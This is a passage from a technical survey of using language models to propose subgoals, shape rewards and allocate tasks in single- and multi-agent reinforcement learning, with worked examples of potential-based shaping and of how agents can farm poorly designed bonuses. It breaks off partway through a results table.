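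False reports of success can do more harm than missed successes, partly because successes are rare. Suppose an agent reaches its subgoal once in an episode of 200 steps. If the detector misses 5% of successes, the agent loses one reward every 20 episodes. If it wrongly reports success on 5% of the other steps, the agent gets about ten false rewards per episode, and fewer than a tenth of its rewards are genuine.

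Missed detections do more harm when they are systematic. If the detector never recognises a certain subgoal, the effect is the same as leaving that subgoal off the list.

Huang and colleagues found that false positives also lowered agents' final scores more than missing rewards did when each false positive was small and could be collected only once. One group of agents got a reward of 0.1 the first time they reached certain irrelevant places, while another group got no reward for some of the real subgoals.

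The main experiment used instructions written by experts, so the subgoals were sound and any harm came from the detector. The table shows scores in three games for a detector modelled on ELLM's. The novelty reward comes from a method called DEIR.

| Reward added to the task's own | Montezuma's Revenge | MiniGrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
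| Similarity to the instruction | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| Similarity and novelty | 0.178 | 30.9 | 11.8 |
| Corrected similarity and novelty | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |

Agents with the similarity reward did no better than agents with no added reward, and in two games they did clearly worse. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents earned rewards for falling off cliffs.

The correction in the last row gives a single reward when the similarity passes a high threshold, which the researchers set using known successes. It also reduces the reward for instructions that the detector reports as fulfilled suspiciously often. With this correction, the instructions helped in Montezuma's Revenge but added almost nothing to novelty in MiniGrid. In Crafter, the agents still did better without the instructions.

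### How an agent can farm a bonus

A reward can also fail even when every detection is correct. Suppose an agent stands in front of a key. Picking it up takes one step, and walking to the exit takes four more. Reaching the exit gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The discount factor is γ = 0.9, and the agent gets a bonus of 0.5 whenever it picks up the key.

If the agent takes the key and leaves, its return is

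0.5 + 0.9⁴ × 1 = 1.156

But it can also drop the key and pick it up again, earning a bonus on every second step:

0.5 × (1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + …) = 0.5 / (1 − 0.81) = 2.632

The best policy is now to stay by the key forever and never finish the task.

In a well-known case, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not penalize it for riding away, so the agent rode in circles. Klassen (2016) recounts this in a university lecture, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

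An obvious remedy is to give each bonus only once per episode, as ELLM does. Picking up the key and staying there then earns just 0.5, so leaving is better. But a one-time bonus can still cause a permanent detour. Suppose the language model also lists a second key, which is useless. The agent can pick it up two steps after the first key, but doing so delays the exit by four steps. With a bonus for each key, the detour earns

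0.5 + 0.9² × 0.5 + 0.9⁸ × 1 = 1.335

This is more than the 1.156 for leaving directly, so even a fully trained agent would keep collecting the useless key.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids both problems. Each state s gets a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for states that seem closer to success. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the extra reward

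F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains when it moves to a state with a higher potential, but pays when it goes back.

To see the effect on a whole episode, take the states s₀, s₁, …, s_N and add up the discounted extra rewards:

Σₜ γᵗF = [γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γᴺΦ(s_N) − γᴺ⁻¹Φ(s_N₋₁)]

Each potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Everything cancels except the two ends, which is why mathematicians call this a telescoping sum:

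Σₜ γᵗF = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains. In a task that never ends, the first term shrinks to zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Either way, the total extra reward depends only on where the agent started.

The same holds from any state onwards. If Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following some policy afterwards, shaping changes it to

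Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

Shaping subtracts the same number from the value of every action available in state s, so the best action remains the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of extra reward guarantees this in every environment.

In the key example, let the potential be 0.5 while the agent holds the key and 0 otherwise, including at the exit. The extra rewards are then:

- Picking up the key: 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45
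- Dropping it: 0.9 × 0 − 0.5 = −0.5
- Taking a step with it: 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.05
- Reaching the exit with it: 0.9 × 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, in addition to the task's reward of 1

Picking up the key and dropping it one step later gives 0.45 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0. For the agent that leaves, the return is

0.45 − 0.05 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³) + 0.5 × 0.9⁴ = 0.656

This equals 0.9⁴, the return without any extra reward. The table compares the three plans, with an extra potential of 0.5 for holding the useless key.

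| Plan | Task reward only | Repeatable bonus | One-time bonus | Potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the key and leave | 0.656 | 1.156 | 1.156 | 0.656 |
| Pick up and drop the key forever | 0 | 2.632 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Fetch the useless key as well | 0.430 | 1.335 | 1.335 | 0.430 |

The guarantee holds only if the shaping uses the same discount factor as the return, the potential depends on the agent's situation and not on its next action, and the potential is zero at the end of every episode, including those that run out of time. Suppose the key's potential is 2 and the episode stops after five steps. If the potential is still 2 at the end, an agent that takes the key and waits collects 0.9⁵ × 2 = 1.18, more than the 0.656 it would get for leaving.

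The potential does not have to be correct. If a detector always wrongly identifies the same wall as the exit, the potential is too high there, but the agent loses the reward it gained on arriving when it leaves.

### What a wrong subgoal still costs

The guarantee covers which policy is best, but not how long the agent takes to find it. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proves that an agent with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as one without shaping whose initial Q-values include the potential.

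If the potential is 0.5 for holding a useless key, the agent in effect starts by overrating that state by 0.5, and it has to visit the state repeatedly to correct the estimate. If each visit removes a tenth of the error, the agent needs 22 visits to bring the error below 0.05. In practice the correction is slower, because the agent also overrates the steps leading to the key. An agent with limited experience may run out before it finds the right route.

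Good potentials speed up learning because the agent starts with roughly correct value estimates. The potentials can come from the distance to the goal, the number of subgoals completed, or plans that a separate program has checked.

### STO-RL: shaping a fixed dataset

Gu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *STO-RL*, build a potential from a language model's subgoals. They use it in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from recorded episodes and cannot try anything new. The method has four steps:

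1. GPT-5 receives a map of a maze with the start and the goal. It divides the maze into an ordered series of stages and lists the cells in each.
2. The lists give a function h that maps each state to its stage, k = h(s), from 1 to K.
3. The potential at step t is Φ = −(t/T) × (1/k), where T is the maximum length of an episode. It rises when the agent reaches a later stage and falls as time passes.
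4. The method adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of every recorded step. A standard offline algorithm, IQL, then learns from the new rewards.

If γ is greater than (T − 1)/T, every step that does not advance to a later stage gets a negative extra reward, which encourages faster progress.

The appendix to Gu and colleagues' paper shows what happens when the order contains a mistake. In the larger of two mazes, GPT-5 listed a dead-end corridor as stage 3 of 4. The correct route goes straight from stage 2 to stage 4. With the researchers' settings (T = 500, γ = 0.999), an agent in stage 2 at step 100 would get these extra rewards:

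| Move | Extra reward |
|---|---|
| Stay in stage 2 | −0.001 |
| Enter the dead end (stage 3) | +0.033 |
| Come back out on the following step | −0.035 |
| Go directly to stage 4 | +0.050 |

The mistake makes the dead end briefly attractive, but the agent loses the gain when it leaves.

The researchers made 1,000 recordings for each task by mixing an expert policy's actions with random ones. In two small grid worlds, every method found the shortest path, and STO-RL's only advantage was that it needed fewer training iterations. The two mazes, in which the agent pushes a ball, were harder. The table shows results over 100 trials.

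| | U-shaped maze: success | Steps | Larger maze: success | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The recordings themselves | 49% | 191 | 51% | 415 |
| IQL, no subgoals | 24% | 199 | 17% | 468 |
| Imitation with GPT-5's subgoals | 21% | 198 | 58% | 407 |
| HIQL, which learns its own subgoals | 47% | 197 | 38% | 417 |
| STO-RL | 68% | 195 | 55% | 381 |

The comparison with IQL best isolates the effect of shaping, because STO-RL uses the same algorithm with different rewards. Shaping raised the success rate by 44 percentage points in one maze and 38 in the other. In the larger maze, however, plain imitation with the same subgoals did about as well. Gu and colleagues also tried subgoals from Grok 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Max in that maze. Some of the sequences contained dead ends, but the agents' success rates remained competitive.

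It is less clear how much the language model's knowledge contributed. The prompt contained the whole map, and an ordinary shortest-path program could have calculated a correct potential from it. The researchers also did not test a single-stage version, which would have shown how much of the gain comes from the time pressure alone.

The claim that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged also needs a qualification, because the potential in Gu and colleagues' proof is not zero at the end of an episode. In the four-room grid world, with three stages and T = 100, an agent that runs out of time in the first stage loses 0.405 in total, while one that runs out in the last stage loses 0.135. In these mazes, the difference encourages behavior that the task already rewards. But in an environment with more chance events, an agent might prefer a route that reliably gets close to the goal over one that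 reaches it more often.

### SKILL-LR: training an agent on each decomposition

STO-RL uses the language model's first answer and cannot correct it. Shoaeinaeini and Harrison's method, SKILL-LR, prompts the model for several decompositions, trains an agent on each, and keeps the one with the highest average return.

One study tested subgoal rewards in DoorKey, a grid world where the agent needs a key to reach the exit. The agent learned fastest with three subgoals: pick up the key, open the door, and reach the goal. Adding two more, walking to the key and walking to the door, shortened the gaps between rewards but slowed learning. The agent also learned more slowly when given only the instruction "go to goal".

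SKILL-LR then rewards the agent as follows:

1. The image model CLIP identifies the current subgoal from the picture. It learns from labels that a program derives from the simulator's state. After 30 small updates, its accuracy on the training images rose from 81% to 100%.
2. A language model writes several functions that describe how a step contributes to the current subgoal. After checking that they run, the method has the language model pick the best.
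3. A network reads the function's output over the episode and predicts the final return. The reward for each step is the change in that prediction.

These rewards also add up to the last prediction minus the first, so the agent gains nothing by picking up and dropping the key if the prediction returns to its earlier level. But SKILL-LR replaces the task's reward instead of adding to it, leaves out the discount factor and keeps retraining the predictor, so Ng and colleagues' proof does not apply to it.

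The researchers compared SKILL-LR with four other methods, all using the learning algorithm PPO:

- PPO with only the task's reward.
- RUDDER, which also rewards changes in a predicted return but works from the raw states and actions.
- LaRe, which adds features written by a language model but has no subgoals.
- A version of SKILL-LR whose reward function considers the whole task instead of the current subgoal.

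In DoorKey, SKILL-LR learned fastest and varied least across four runs. It came close to the maximum return within a few hundred thousand steps. The version without a current subgoal was slower and less stable, which suggests that the subgoals themselves helped. However, the other methods eventually caught up, and plain PPO sometimes finished about 5% higher.

The second task had two locked doors, and the researchers made it easier by removing the action for dropping a key. SKILL-LR again did best over three runs. But RUDDER failed in every run because of numerical errors, and LaRe and the version without a current subgoal each completed only one run. The result is therefore mainly a comparison with plain PPO, which learned much more slowly.

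The learning curves leave out the experience used to choose the decomposition, and Shoaeinaeini and Harrison do not report that amount. If each of the three candidates in DoorKey trained for as long as the final agent, the whole procedure would use four times as much experience as the final run. It would then save experience only if plain PPO needed more than four times as many steps as the final run. Stopping weak candidates early would use less experience, but short runs less reliably show which decomposition is best.

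Selecting a decomposition by return also requires some agents to succeed. In DoorKey, PPO can learn the task without subgoals, so the candidates' returns soon differ. If a task is so hard that every candidate's return stays at zero, returns can't be used to choose between decompositions, even though good subgoals matter most in such tasks.

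## Dividing a task among several agents

Some tasks need more than one agent, or go faster with several. A method that divides such a task into subgoals must also decide which agent pursues which subgoal, a step called subgoal allocation. A language model can do this as well.

### Which moment, and which agent

An agent working alone has to learn which of its earlier actions earned a reward, a problem called temporal credit assignment. In a team that shares one reward, each agent also has to learn whether it contributed, which is called structural credit assignment.

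*Learning Symbolic Task Decompositions for Multi-Agent Teams* (Shah, Lauffer and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three repair robots. Two robots have to meet at headquarters, and then the team has to visit a red station and a yellow one. Suppose robots 1 and 2 meet, robot 2 visits both stations, and robot 3 never moves. All three get the same reward, so robot 3 learns that standing still is a good policy.

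A shared reward is also harder to find. In the earlier twelve-action example, one agent needed about 4¹² (17 million) random tries to find the correct sequence. Two agents that must each find such a sequence in the same try need about 4²⁴, or 280 trillion. Three shared subgoals reduce this to 3 × 4⁸ = 196,608, though both agents still have to get each stage right in the same try. If each agent has its own subgoals and rewards, it needs 256 tries per stage on average. The slower of the two needs about 384, so the three stages take about 1,150 tries in total.

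The last figure holds only if each agent can succeed regardless of what the other does, which is often not the case. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?* (2026), a theoretical analysis of teams of language models, finds that the difficulties of subtasks accumulate when the subtasks depend on each other.

### Why earlier methods produced irrelevant subgoals

The standard approach to structural credit assignment is value decomposition. Methods such as QMIX learn to split the team's expected return into a part for each agent. This helps only after the team has found some reward.

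Other methods, including MASER, LDSA and ROMA, therefore generate subgoals automatically. They have to learn which goals the team should pursue, how to split each goal, which agent gets each part and how to achieve it, all from the same rare reward. Many also encourage the subgoals to differ from one another, but different subgoals may not help with the task. For example, two cooks in a kitchen could stand in a new pair of corners every time without getting closer to serving a meal. Li, Qiao and colleagues (2023) argue in *Semantically Aligned Task Decomposition in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that such methods waste experience on many subgoals that have little to do with the reward. Novelty rewards for single agents have the same weakness.

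### How SAMA works

Li and colleagues' own method, SAMA, uses a language model (GPT-4 by default) to generate goals, divide them into subgoals and assign these to agents. The agents use reinforcement learning only to learn how to achieve their subgoals. Li and colleagues later published the method as *Multi-Agent Credit Assignment with Pretrained Language Models* (2025).

In Overcooked, a cooking game for two players, the preparation has six steps:

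1. The language model reads the source text of four research papers about the game, paragraph by paragraph. It keeps the paragraphs that would help a player and condenses them into a manual.
2. With access to the game's code, the model translates numerical states into sentences, such as one saying that both pots are cooking and a plate is on the counter.
3. It extracts from the manual a list of objects that players can use, such as onions and plates.
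4. It invents varied game states and writes subgoals for them. Having these in advance avoids constant queries during training.
5. For each distinct subgoal, it writes a Python function that returns 1 if the agent has achieved the subgoal and 0 otherwise.
6. The agents train on these subgoals, with the functions' output as their reward. Their goal-conditioned policy takes the manual, the subgoal and the observation as input.

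When the team plays, the language model takes a description of the current state and proposes the next goal for the whole team. It splits the goal into one subgoal per agent and assigns each subgoal to an agent. If every agent succeeds, the model moves on to the next goal.

If any agent fails, SAMA resets the game and has the agents repeat their earlier subgoals until they are back where the failed plan began. The model then tries to find the mistake and writes a new plan, with up to three replanning trials allowed. Replanning works only because the trained agents always act the same way in the same state, so the replay leads back to the same place.

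The procedure requires some manual work. People wrote the prompts, which include a worked example for each stage of planning, and adapted these examples to each kitchen.

### Two chefs and no onions

In one kitchen, called Forced Coordination, a wall separates the chefs. The onions and plates are on the left, and the pots and serving counter are on the right. The chefs can pass things across a shared counter. A soup needs three onions, and each chef can carry only one at a time.

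Suppose the kitchen has just opened and the team's goal is to make soup. The table shows two ways of dividing the work.

| Plan | Left chef | Right chef | Can both start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First plan | Take an onion from storage to the shared counter | Take an onion from the shared counter to a pot | No, the counter is empty |
| Revised plan | Take an onion from storage to the shared counter | Go to the shared counter and wait | Yes |
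| First plan, with an onion already on the counter | Take an onion from storage to the shared counter | Take an onion from the shared counter to a pot | Yes |

Both subgoals in the first plan are sensible, and each goes to the only chef who can do it. But SAMA starts both at once, and the chef on the right has nothing to pick up. During replanning, the language model has to determine whether the division or the allocation caused the failure. Swapping the chefs would make things worse, so it has to divide the goal again.

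Li and colleagues use this case in their prompt to show GPT-4 how to diagnose a failure, so it isn't evidence of how often GPT-4 made the mistake. The underlying problem is that SAMA's plans cannot specify that one subgoal must wait for another. DART-LLM, a planner for teams of robots, has a language model draw a graph of such dependencies, so that independent steps can run in parallel while the others wait for the steps they depend on. According to the survey *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026), this raised the success rate of a small model (8 billion parameters) on complex construction tasks from 45% to 84%.

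### Results in Overcooked and MiniRTS

Li and colleagues tested SAMA in five Overcooked kitchens, with 400 steps per episode and ten random seeds. The team earned 20 points for each soup it served and nothing for the earlier steps. SAMA approached the scores of the best other methods, and sometimes beat them, using about a tenth to a fifth as much training experience. MASER, LDSA and ROMA did poorly.

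The saving is probably smaller than these figures. The researchers left the replanning trials out of the results, so if a plan fails at step 300 and the team needs two trials to correct it, the agents replay about 600 uncounted steps. Replanning also raises SAMA's final score, because SAMA can undo a mistake that would have delayed another team. The researchers altered the map so that an agent uses an object by moving onto it, which leaves fewer actions to learn. Some of the strongest competitors, such as FCP and COLE, use extra experience to train agents to cooperate with unfamiliar partners, but the test measured only how well the agents played with partners from their own training.

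The second game, MiniRTS, is a strategy game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight. Swordsmen beat spearmen, spearmen beat cavalry, and cavalry beat swordsmen. Two agents each controlled half the units, and the only reward was 1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Over 100 test games with each of three seeds, SAMA's win rate came close to that of RED, a method whose agents received ideal commands from a script that knew the enemy's army.

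The experiment shows that GPT-4 could choose which units to build almost as well as the script, although GPT-4's manual listed what each unit was good against. It isn't evidence that SAMA learns from less experience. SAMA's agents started from RED's pretrained policy, and SAMA and RED then trained in the same way, on commands from the script. GPT-4 replaced the script only in the test games. ROMA, the other method in the comparison, had to learn from scratch.

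Even the researchers' sample answers contained a planning error. One answer recommends building four more spearmen when three are already available, which would make seven, but the same prompt limits each type of unit to six.

### Which parts of SAMA matter

Li and colleagues changed one part of SAMA at a time. The table includes DEPS and Plan4MC, two single-agent planners for Minecraft. The researchers used them to generate the team's goals and left the rest of SAMA unchanged.

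| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4 | Much worse |
| No list of objects | Much worse |
| No replanning | Worse, though the gain from replanning usually became clear only with more than one trial |
| Some subgoals replaced by random ones | Worse as the share of random subgoals rose |
| All goals planned at the start, as in DEPS | Worse |
| Goals found by searching a graph of skills, as in Plan4MC | Slightly better |
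| Checking code written by people | Slightly better in Overcooked, about the same in MiniRTS |
| Three worked examples per prompt instead of one | No consistent improvement |
| Three agents instead of two, in MiniRTS | Little change |

The test with random subgoals checks whether the agents follow their subgoals at all. If they had learned to play well while ignoring them, random subgoals would not have hurt their performance.

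Without the list of objects, the language model worded its goals more freely, and the agents had to learn from text full of irrelevant detail. A narrower range of goals made both planning and the agents' learning easier.

One of the published checking functions is meant to detect that an agent has put an onion in the pot. As written, it returns 1 whenever the ingredient is valid and the pot isn't full, so it tests whether an onion could go in. To detect that one has gone in, it would have to compare the number of onions before and after. Li and colleagues suggest that the need for such comparisons explains why handwritten code did better in Overcooked. In MiniRTS, the code mostly had to recognise new units and buildings.

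### The frozen lake

In a test of 20 episodes, none of the study's language-model planners (SAMA and the versions with DEPS and Plan4MC) could solve a two-agent version of FrozenLake, a simple grid game. Each agent has to cross a frozen lake and reach a target without falling through a hole. It observes only its own coordinates and the other agent's, and it gets a reward of 1 for reaching the target and nothing otherwise.

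This failure matters as much as the success in Overcooked. A language model can supply the rule that onions go into soup before anyone serves it, which holds in every kitchen. It can also supply the rule that people should avoid holes in the ice, but not the locations of the holes. The agents can learn those only by falling in and remembering where it happened. SAMA keeps a record of at most three failed plans, which provides little information about where the holes are.

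Giving the model a map, as STO-RL did for its mazes, would remove this difficulty, but an ordinary route-finding program could then plan the crossing too. The test compared language-model planners only with each other, so it doesn't measure how much experience agents without such a planner would have needed.

### SAMA in other researchers' tests

*MARS-RA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared SAMA with the paper's own method. SAMA again did well in the five Overcooked kitchens after a million training steps. The paper's method did about as well overall and better in two of them.

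They also built three tasks for simulated robots: two robots pass through a doorway, three robots herd sheep, and four robots collect balls. The robots see only through their own cameras, and they drop out for a while when their batteries run down. SAMA was still below 50% on all three tasks after 50 million steps. Wang and colleagues suggest that its subgoals suit games with clearly separate stages, which sheep herding lacks. SAMA was also unremarkable in Pistonball, a simple task with little to divide, in which ten agents move a ball by raising and lowering pistons.

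MARS-RA itself uses a model to assign credit, not subgoals. At each training step, Gemini 2.5 Pro looks at the camera images of two robots and judges which one is contributing more to the team. The method does this for every pair and fits a score c for each robot, so that

P(robot i wins against robot j) = exp(cᵢ) / [exp(cᵢ) + exp(cⱼ)]

It then rescales the scores to add up to 1 and uses them as potentials for reward shaping. Suppose robot A has a potential of 0.75 and robot B has 0.25, and a step later both have 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.99, the extra rewards are

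- Robot A: 0.99 × 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.255
- Robot B: 0.99 × 0.5 − 0.25 = +0.245

The two always nearly cancel because the potentials add up to 1. The method therefore moves credit between robots but doesn't distinguish a team in which everyone works hard from one in which everyone stands still, so the task's own reward has to do that.

MARS-RA succeeded in roughly half of attempts at the doorway and ball tasks and about 70% at herding. In a trial with two real robots, it got them through a doorway in 16 of 25 runs. Learning was much less steady when the model gave each robot a score directly instead of comparing pairs. The model's comparisons were right more than 70% of the time, and most errors came when all the robots were facing a wall.

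Language models can also assign credit to individual agents. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes LLM-MCA, in which a model reads the whole team's history and writes an assessment of each agent, and QLLM, in which a model writes a program that calculates each agent's share of the credit.

### Allocating skills and routes

If the agents already have useful skills, the language model only has to decide which agent uses which skill. In *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games*, Hösch, Sestini and colleagues (2026) tested this in a shooting game where two teams of two fight to hold a zone. They trained four skills separately: moving to the zone, fighting, defending the zone and retreating to recover health. Every half second, the open model Gemma 3 27B assigned one skill to each player on its team.

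They compared this team with one that used handwritten rules to choose among the same skills, and with one that had learned a single policy for the whole game. Each pair of teams played 1,000 games.

| Match | First team won | Second team won | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model against single policy | 67.0% | 19.2% | 13.8% |
| Handwritten rules against single policy | 72.2% | 16.8% | 11.0% |
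| Handwritten rules against language model | 51.5% | 46.4% | 2.1% |

The single-policy agents killed about two opponents for every death, the best ratio of the three, but lost most of their games because they had not learned to hold the zone.

The difference between the language model and the rules in the last row could be chance or a modest advantage for the rules, so Hösch and colleagues go too far in calling the two statistically equivalent. The model's prompt contained advice on when to use each skill and how to coordinate, so people had written rules for both teams. Training the four skills also took more experience than training the single policy, 40 million steps in total compared with 30 million.

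The team with the language model won 25.6% of its games against people, compared with 13.3% for the rules and 1.1% for the single policy. Nine of the 15 people who played against all three found the team with the language model the most humanlike.

In *L2M2* (2025), Geng, Pateria and colleagues used a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to direct groups of agents across a map. The model picks one of up to eight directions for each agent, and the agents learn the individual movements. In simple simulated worlds, this approach did about as well as the methods it was compared with, using 15–20% as much training experience.

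On a larger StarCraft II map with preset waypoints, the team reached its destination in 98.75% of attempts, compared with 83.13% for a rule-based controller. Without waypoints, it succeeded in 68.13% of attempts while the other methods failed, but its agents had already trained on the version with waypoints. The prompt also listed how far each agent would be from the destination after every possible move, so much of the route planning consisted of comparing numbers.

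### Allocation in newer tests

In tests of robot planners, language models have allocated work well in some cases and poorly in others. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* cites a success rate of 71% for SMART-LLM, a planner that used GPT-4, against 14% for rule-based allocation. In a later comparison in *Hierarchical LLM-Based Multi-Agent Framework with Prompt Optimization for Multi-Robot Task Planning* (2026), SMART-LLM with GPT-4o succeeded in 70% of one group of tasks, but only 20% and 6% of two others. *IMR-LLM* (2026), a study of industrial robots, found that mistakes became more common as tasks grew more complex. One typical mistake was giving a job to a robot that couldn't reach it.

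Cooking games have become a much easier test for language-model agents since 2023. In *Theory of Scene* (2026), pairs of agents delivered the dish in almost every episode of an Overcooked-style game, so the paper compared how many dishes each pair could deliver in 50 steps. However, both agents could reach every station, so they didn't face the difficulty of Overcooked's Forced Coordination layout, where each agent can reach only some stations and the two must pass items to each other.

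Such teams still do poorly in harder worlds. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), teams of language models earned only about 6% of the available reward. They were better at handing something over, where one agent can act first and another can finish later, than at acting at the same moment. These agents chose their own actions, so the low score reflects poor control as well as poor planning.

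### Robot soccer

Scoring in soccer may take a dribble, a pass, a run and a shot by different players, each at the right time. Agents playing at random rarely produce such a sequence, a problem Hill (2025) calls "task sparsity" in *Generative World Models of Tasks*. Hill argues that extra rewards for getting closer to the goal don't solve it, since they don't teach agents to pass or make space.

Hill reviews seven papers on robot soccer from 2024 and finds a trend towards dividing the game into explicit steps. In one method, HS-MARL, a conventional planning program splits "score a goal" into getting the ball, moving into position and shooting. It then assigns these steps to agents that have learned to carry them out. People have to describe the game to the planner in a formal language, and Hill proposes that a language model could supply the plans instead.

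For a give-and-go, the model might write four steps: player A dribbles towards player B, A passes to B, A runs past a defender into open space, and B returns the ball. In Hill's design, each step also has conditions for when it may start and when it is complete. For example, A can pass only while holding the ball, and can start the run only once B has it. Before the players act, a separate check tests the plan for broken conditions and blocked paths and reports any errors to the language model. A check like this would catch the onion mistake, because taking an onion from the counter requires an onion to be there.

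As the agents improve, the environment gradually withdraws the rewards and guidance for individual steps, so the agents have to remember the play themselves. Hill also suggests training some agents on a deliberately wrong plan to measure how much they depend on the plan's quality.

Hill proposes all of this but reports no experiment. The sample design gives one point for each completed step of the give-and-go. Player A has the ball again at the end, so two agents could keep earning points by repeating the play unless the points were available only once. "Open space" is also hard to turn into a position on a field full of moving players.

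Agents can learn team play without a language model or subgoals in words. Su, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Real-World Cooperative and Competitive Soccer with Quadrupedal Robot Teams*, trained four-legged robots with two levels of control, a learned strategy on top of basic skills. The agents learned to pass, intercept and switch roles by playing against earlier versions of themselves. The real robots then played matches against each other and with people.

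### Learning the division by trial and error

Shah and colleagues' method, LOTaD, learns to divide a task among agents and uses no language model. It starts from a reward machine, a diagram of a task's stages and the events that lead from one to the next. For the repair robots, the events are the meeting at headquarters, the signal that follows, and the visits to the two stations.

A program lists ways of dividing the events among the agents so that the whole task is complete whenever every agent has done its part. It keeps ten of these divisions, preferring those that give each agent a small and roughly equal share. Training then works as follows:

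1. At the start of an episode, LOTaD picks one of the ten divisions.
2. Each agent gets a reward for finishing its own part and a small extra reward if the team finishes the task. A robot that stands still while others do its work no longer gets full credit.
3. LOTaD updates a value for each agent's part, V = Σₕ αᴴ⁻ʰ rₕ, where rₕ is the reward in episode h, H is the latest episode and α is below 1. Recent episodes therefore count most.
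4. It averages these values over the agents and favours divisions with a high average, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried.

Because LOTaD averages the agents' values, it can score a division that has never completed the task above one that has. Suppose α = 0.9 and a division has had three episodes, in which one of its two agents always succeeded and the other always failed. Their values are 2.71 and 0, which average 1.36. In another division, both agents failed twice and then succeeded together, so both values are 1 and so is the average. The bonus for rarely tried divisions gives the second division a chance to catch up.

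Shah and colleagues tested LOTaD in the repair task, two tasks with buttons and two Overcooked kitchens. Over five runs, it did better in every environment than agents that each had the whole task as their goal. It also beat a method that used the same criteria to pick one division before training, because several divisions often tied for the best score and some of them suited the environment badly. The comparison favours LOTaD somewhat, since its curves show the best of the ten divisions at each point.

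The agents also needed to know the state of the whole task. In the repair task, only one robot at a time can enter a hazardous area. A robot that has finished its own part there has no reason to leave, even if it is blocking a teammate. When the agents could not see the overall state, the team mostly failed.

The number of candidate divisions also mattered in one of the button tasks, where too few sometimes left out the good ones and too many took too long to test.

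Nobody has compared LOTaD directly with SAMA, and the two depend on different kinds of help. LOTaD can discover which robot is closest to a station, while a language model would need a description of the layout to identify it. But people have to write LOTaD's reward machine and supply a function that detects the machine's events, so LOTaD can only divide a task whose steps somebody has already worked out.

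## When the learner is itself a language model

In most of the methods so far, SIMA 2 being an exception, a language model proposed goals and a separate, much smaller policy learned to reach them. In most work from 2025 and 2026, the agent in training is itself a language model. It reads an observation, writes its reasoning and then writes an action such as "open drawer 2". The same weights hold its commonsense prior and its policy.

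This removes the need for a captioner, at least where the environment already provides text descriptions. Models that process images can take screenshots directly as input.

It also means training can improve the subgoals. Codex stayed the same while an ELLM agent learned, so it kept suggesting "mine grass" no matter how little the agent gained from it. If one model writes both the subgoal and the action, training on the task's reward can change both.

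Training can also reinforce the model's errors. Suppose an agent inspects a cup under a lamp for no reason, then washes it and completes its task. Most training methods make every step in a successful attempt more likely, including the pointless one. Yang and colleagues point out that nearly all of these methods assign credit from the return of the complete attempt.

### Learning from a group of attempts

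A common algorithm, GRPO, has the agent attempt the same task several times and compares the results. The credit for attempt i is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Every word the agent wrote in an attempt gets the same credit. If all the attempts in a group fail, their rewards are equal, so the credit is zero and the agent learns nothing. With groups of 8 attempts, an agent that succeeds 1% of the time will fail every attempt in 92% of groups (0.99⁸ ≈ 0.92). The language model's prior makes early successes more likely than random play does, but rewards remain sparse on hard tasks.

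### HiPER: separate credit for subgoals and actions

Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HiPER*, train a single language model to work at two levels. On each turn, the model writes three things in order:

1. KEEP or SWITCH, to continue with its current subgoal or replace it.
2. The subgoal, which it copies after KEEP and writes afresh after SWITCH.
3. An action.

HiPER rewards only the task itself, with no bonus for reaching a subgoal, so there is no subgoal detector to make mistakes and no bonus for the learner to exploit. Subgoals instead affect how the method distributes credit.

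A second network learns two estimates of the return. V_high(s) applies when the agent is about to choose a new subgoal in state s, and V_low(s, o) applies while it pursues subgoal o. Suppose the task is to clean a cup and put it in a cabinet, and the agent's first subgoal is "find a cup". The estimates below are invented, and the calculation is in its simplest form, without discounting.

| Action | Estimate before | Estimate after | Credit |
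|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the counter | 0.45 | 0.50 | +0.05 |
| Open an empty drawer | 0.50 | 0.42 | −0.08 |
| Take the cup | 0.42 | 0.60 | +0.18 |

The last estimate, 0.60, is V_high for the state in which the agent chooses its next subgoal. If V_high was 0.40 when the agent chose "find a cup", that subgoal gets a credit of 0.60 − 0.40 = +0.20. The agent therefore becomes more likely to choose that subgoal, although it becomes less likely to open the drawer.

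The decision whether to switch gets its own credit, (q − β)(V_high − V_low), where q is 1 for SWITCH and 0 for KEEP, and β is the model's probability of choosing SWITCH. Once the agent has the cup, continuing to look for one might be worth only 0.30. If V_high − V_low is also 0.30 and β is 0.2, SWITCH gets 0.8 × 0.30 = +0.24 and KEEP gets −0.2 × 0.30 = −0.06.

Peng and colleagues tested HiPER in ALFWorld, a simulated home described in text, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The table shows success rates over three runs for Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. GiGPO is a variant of GRPO that also compares individual steps.

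| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
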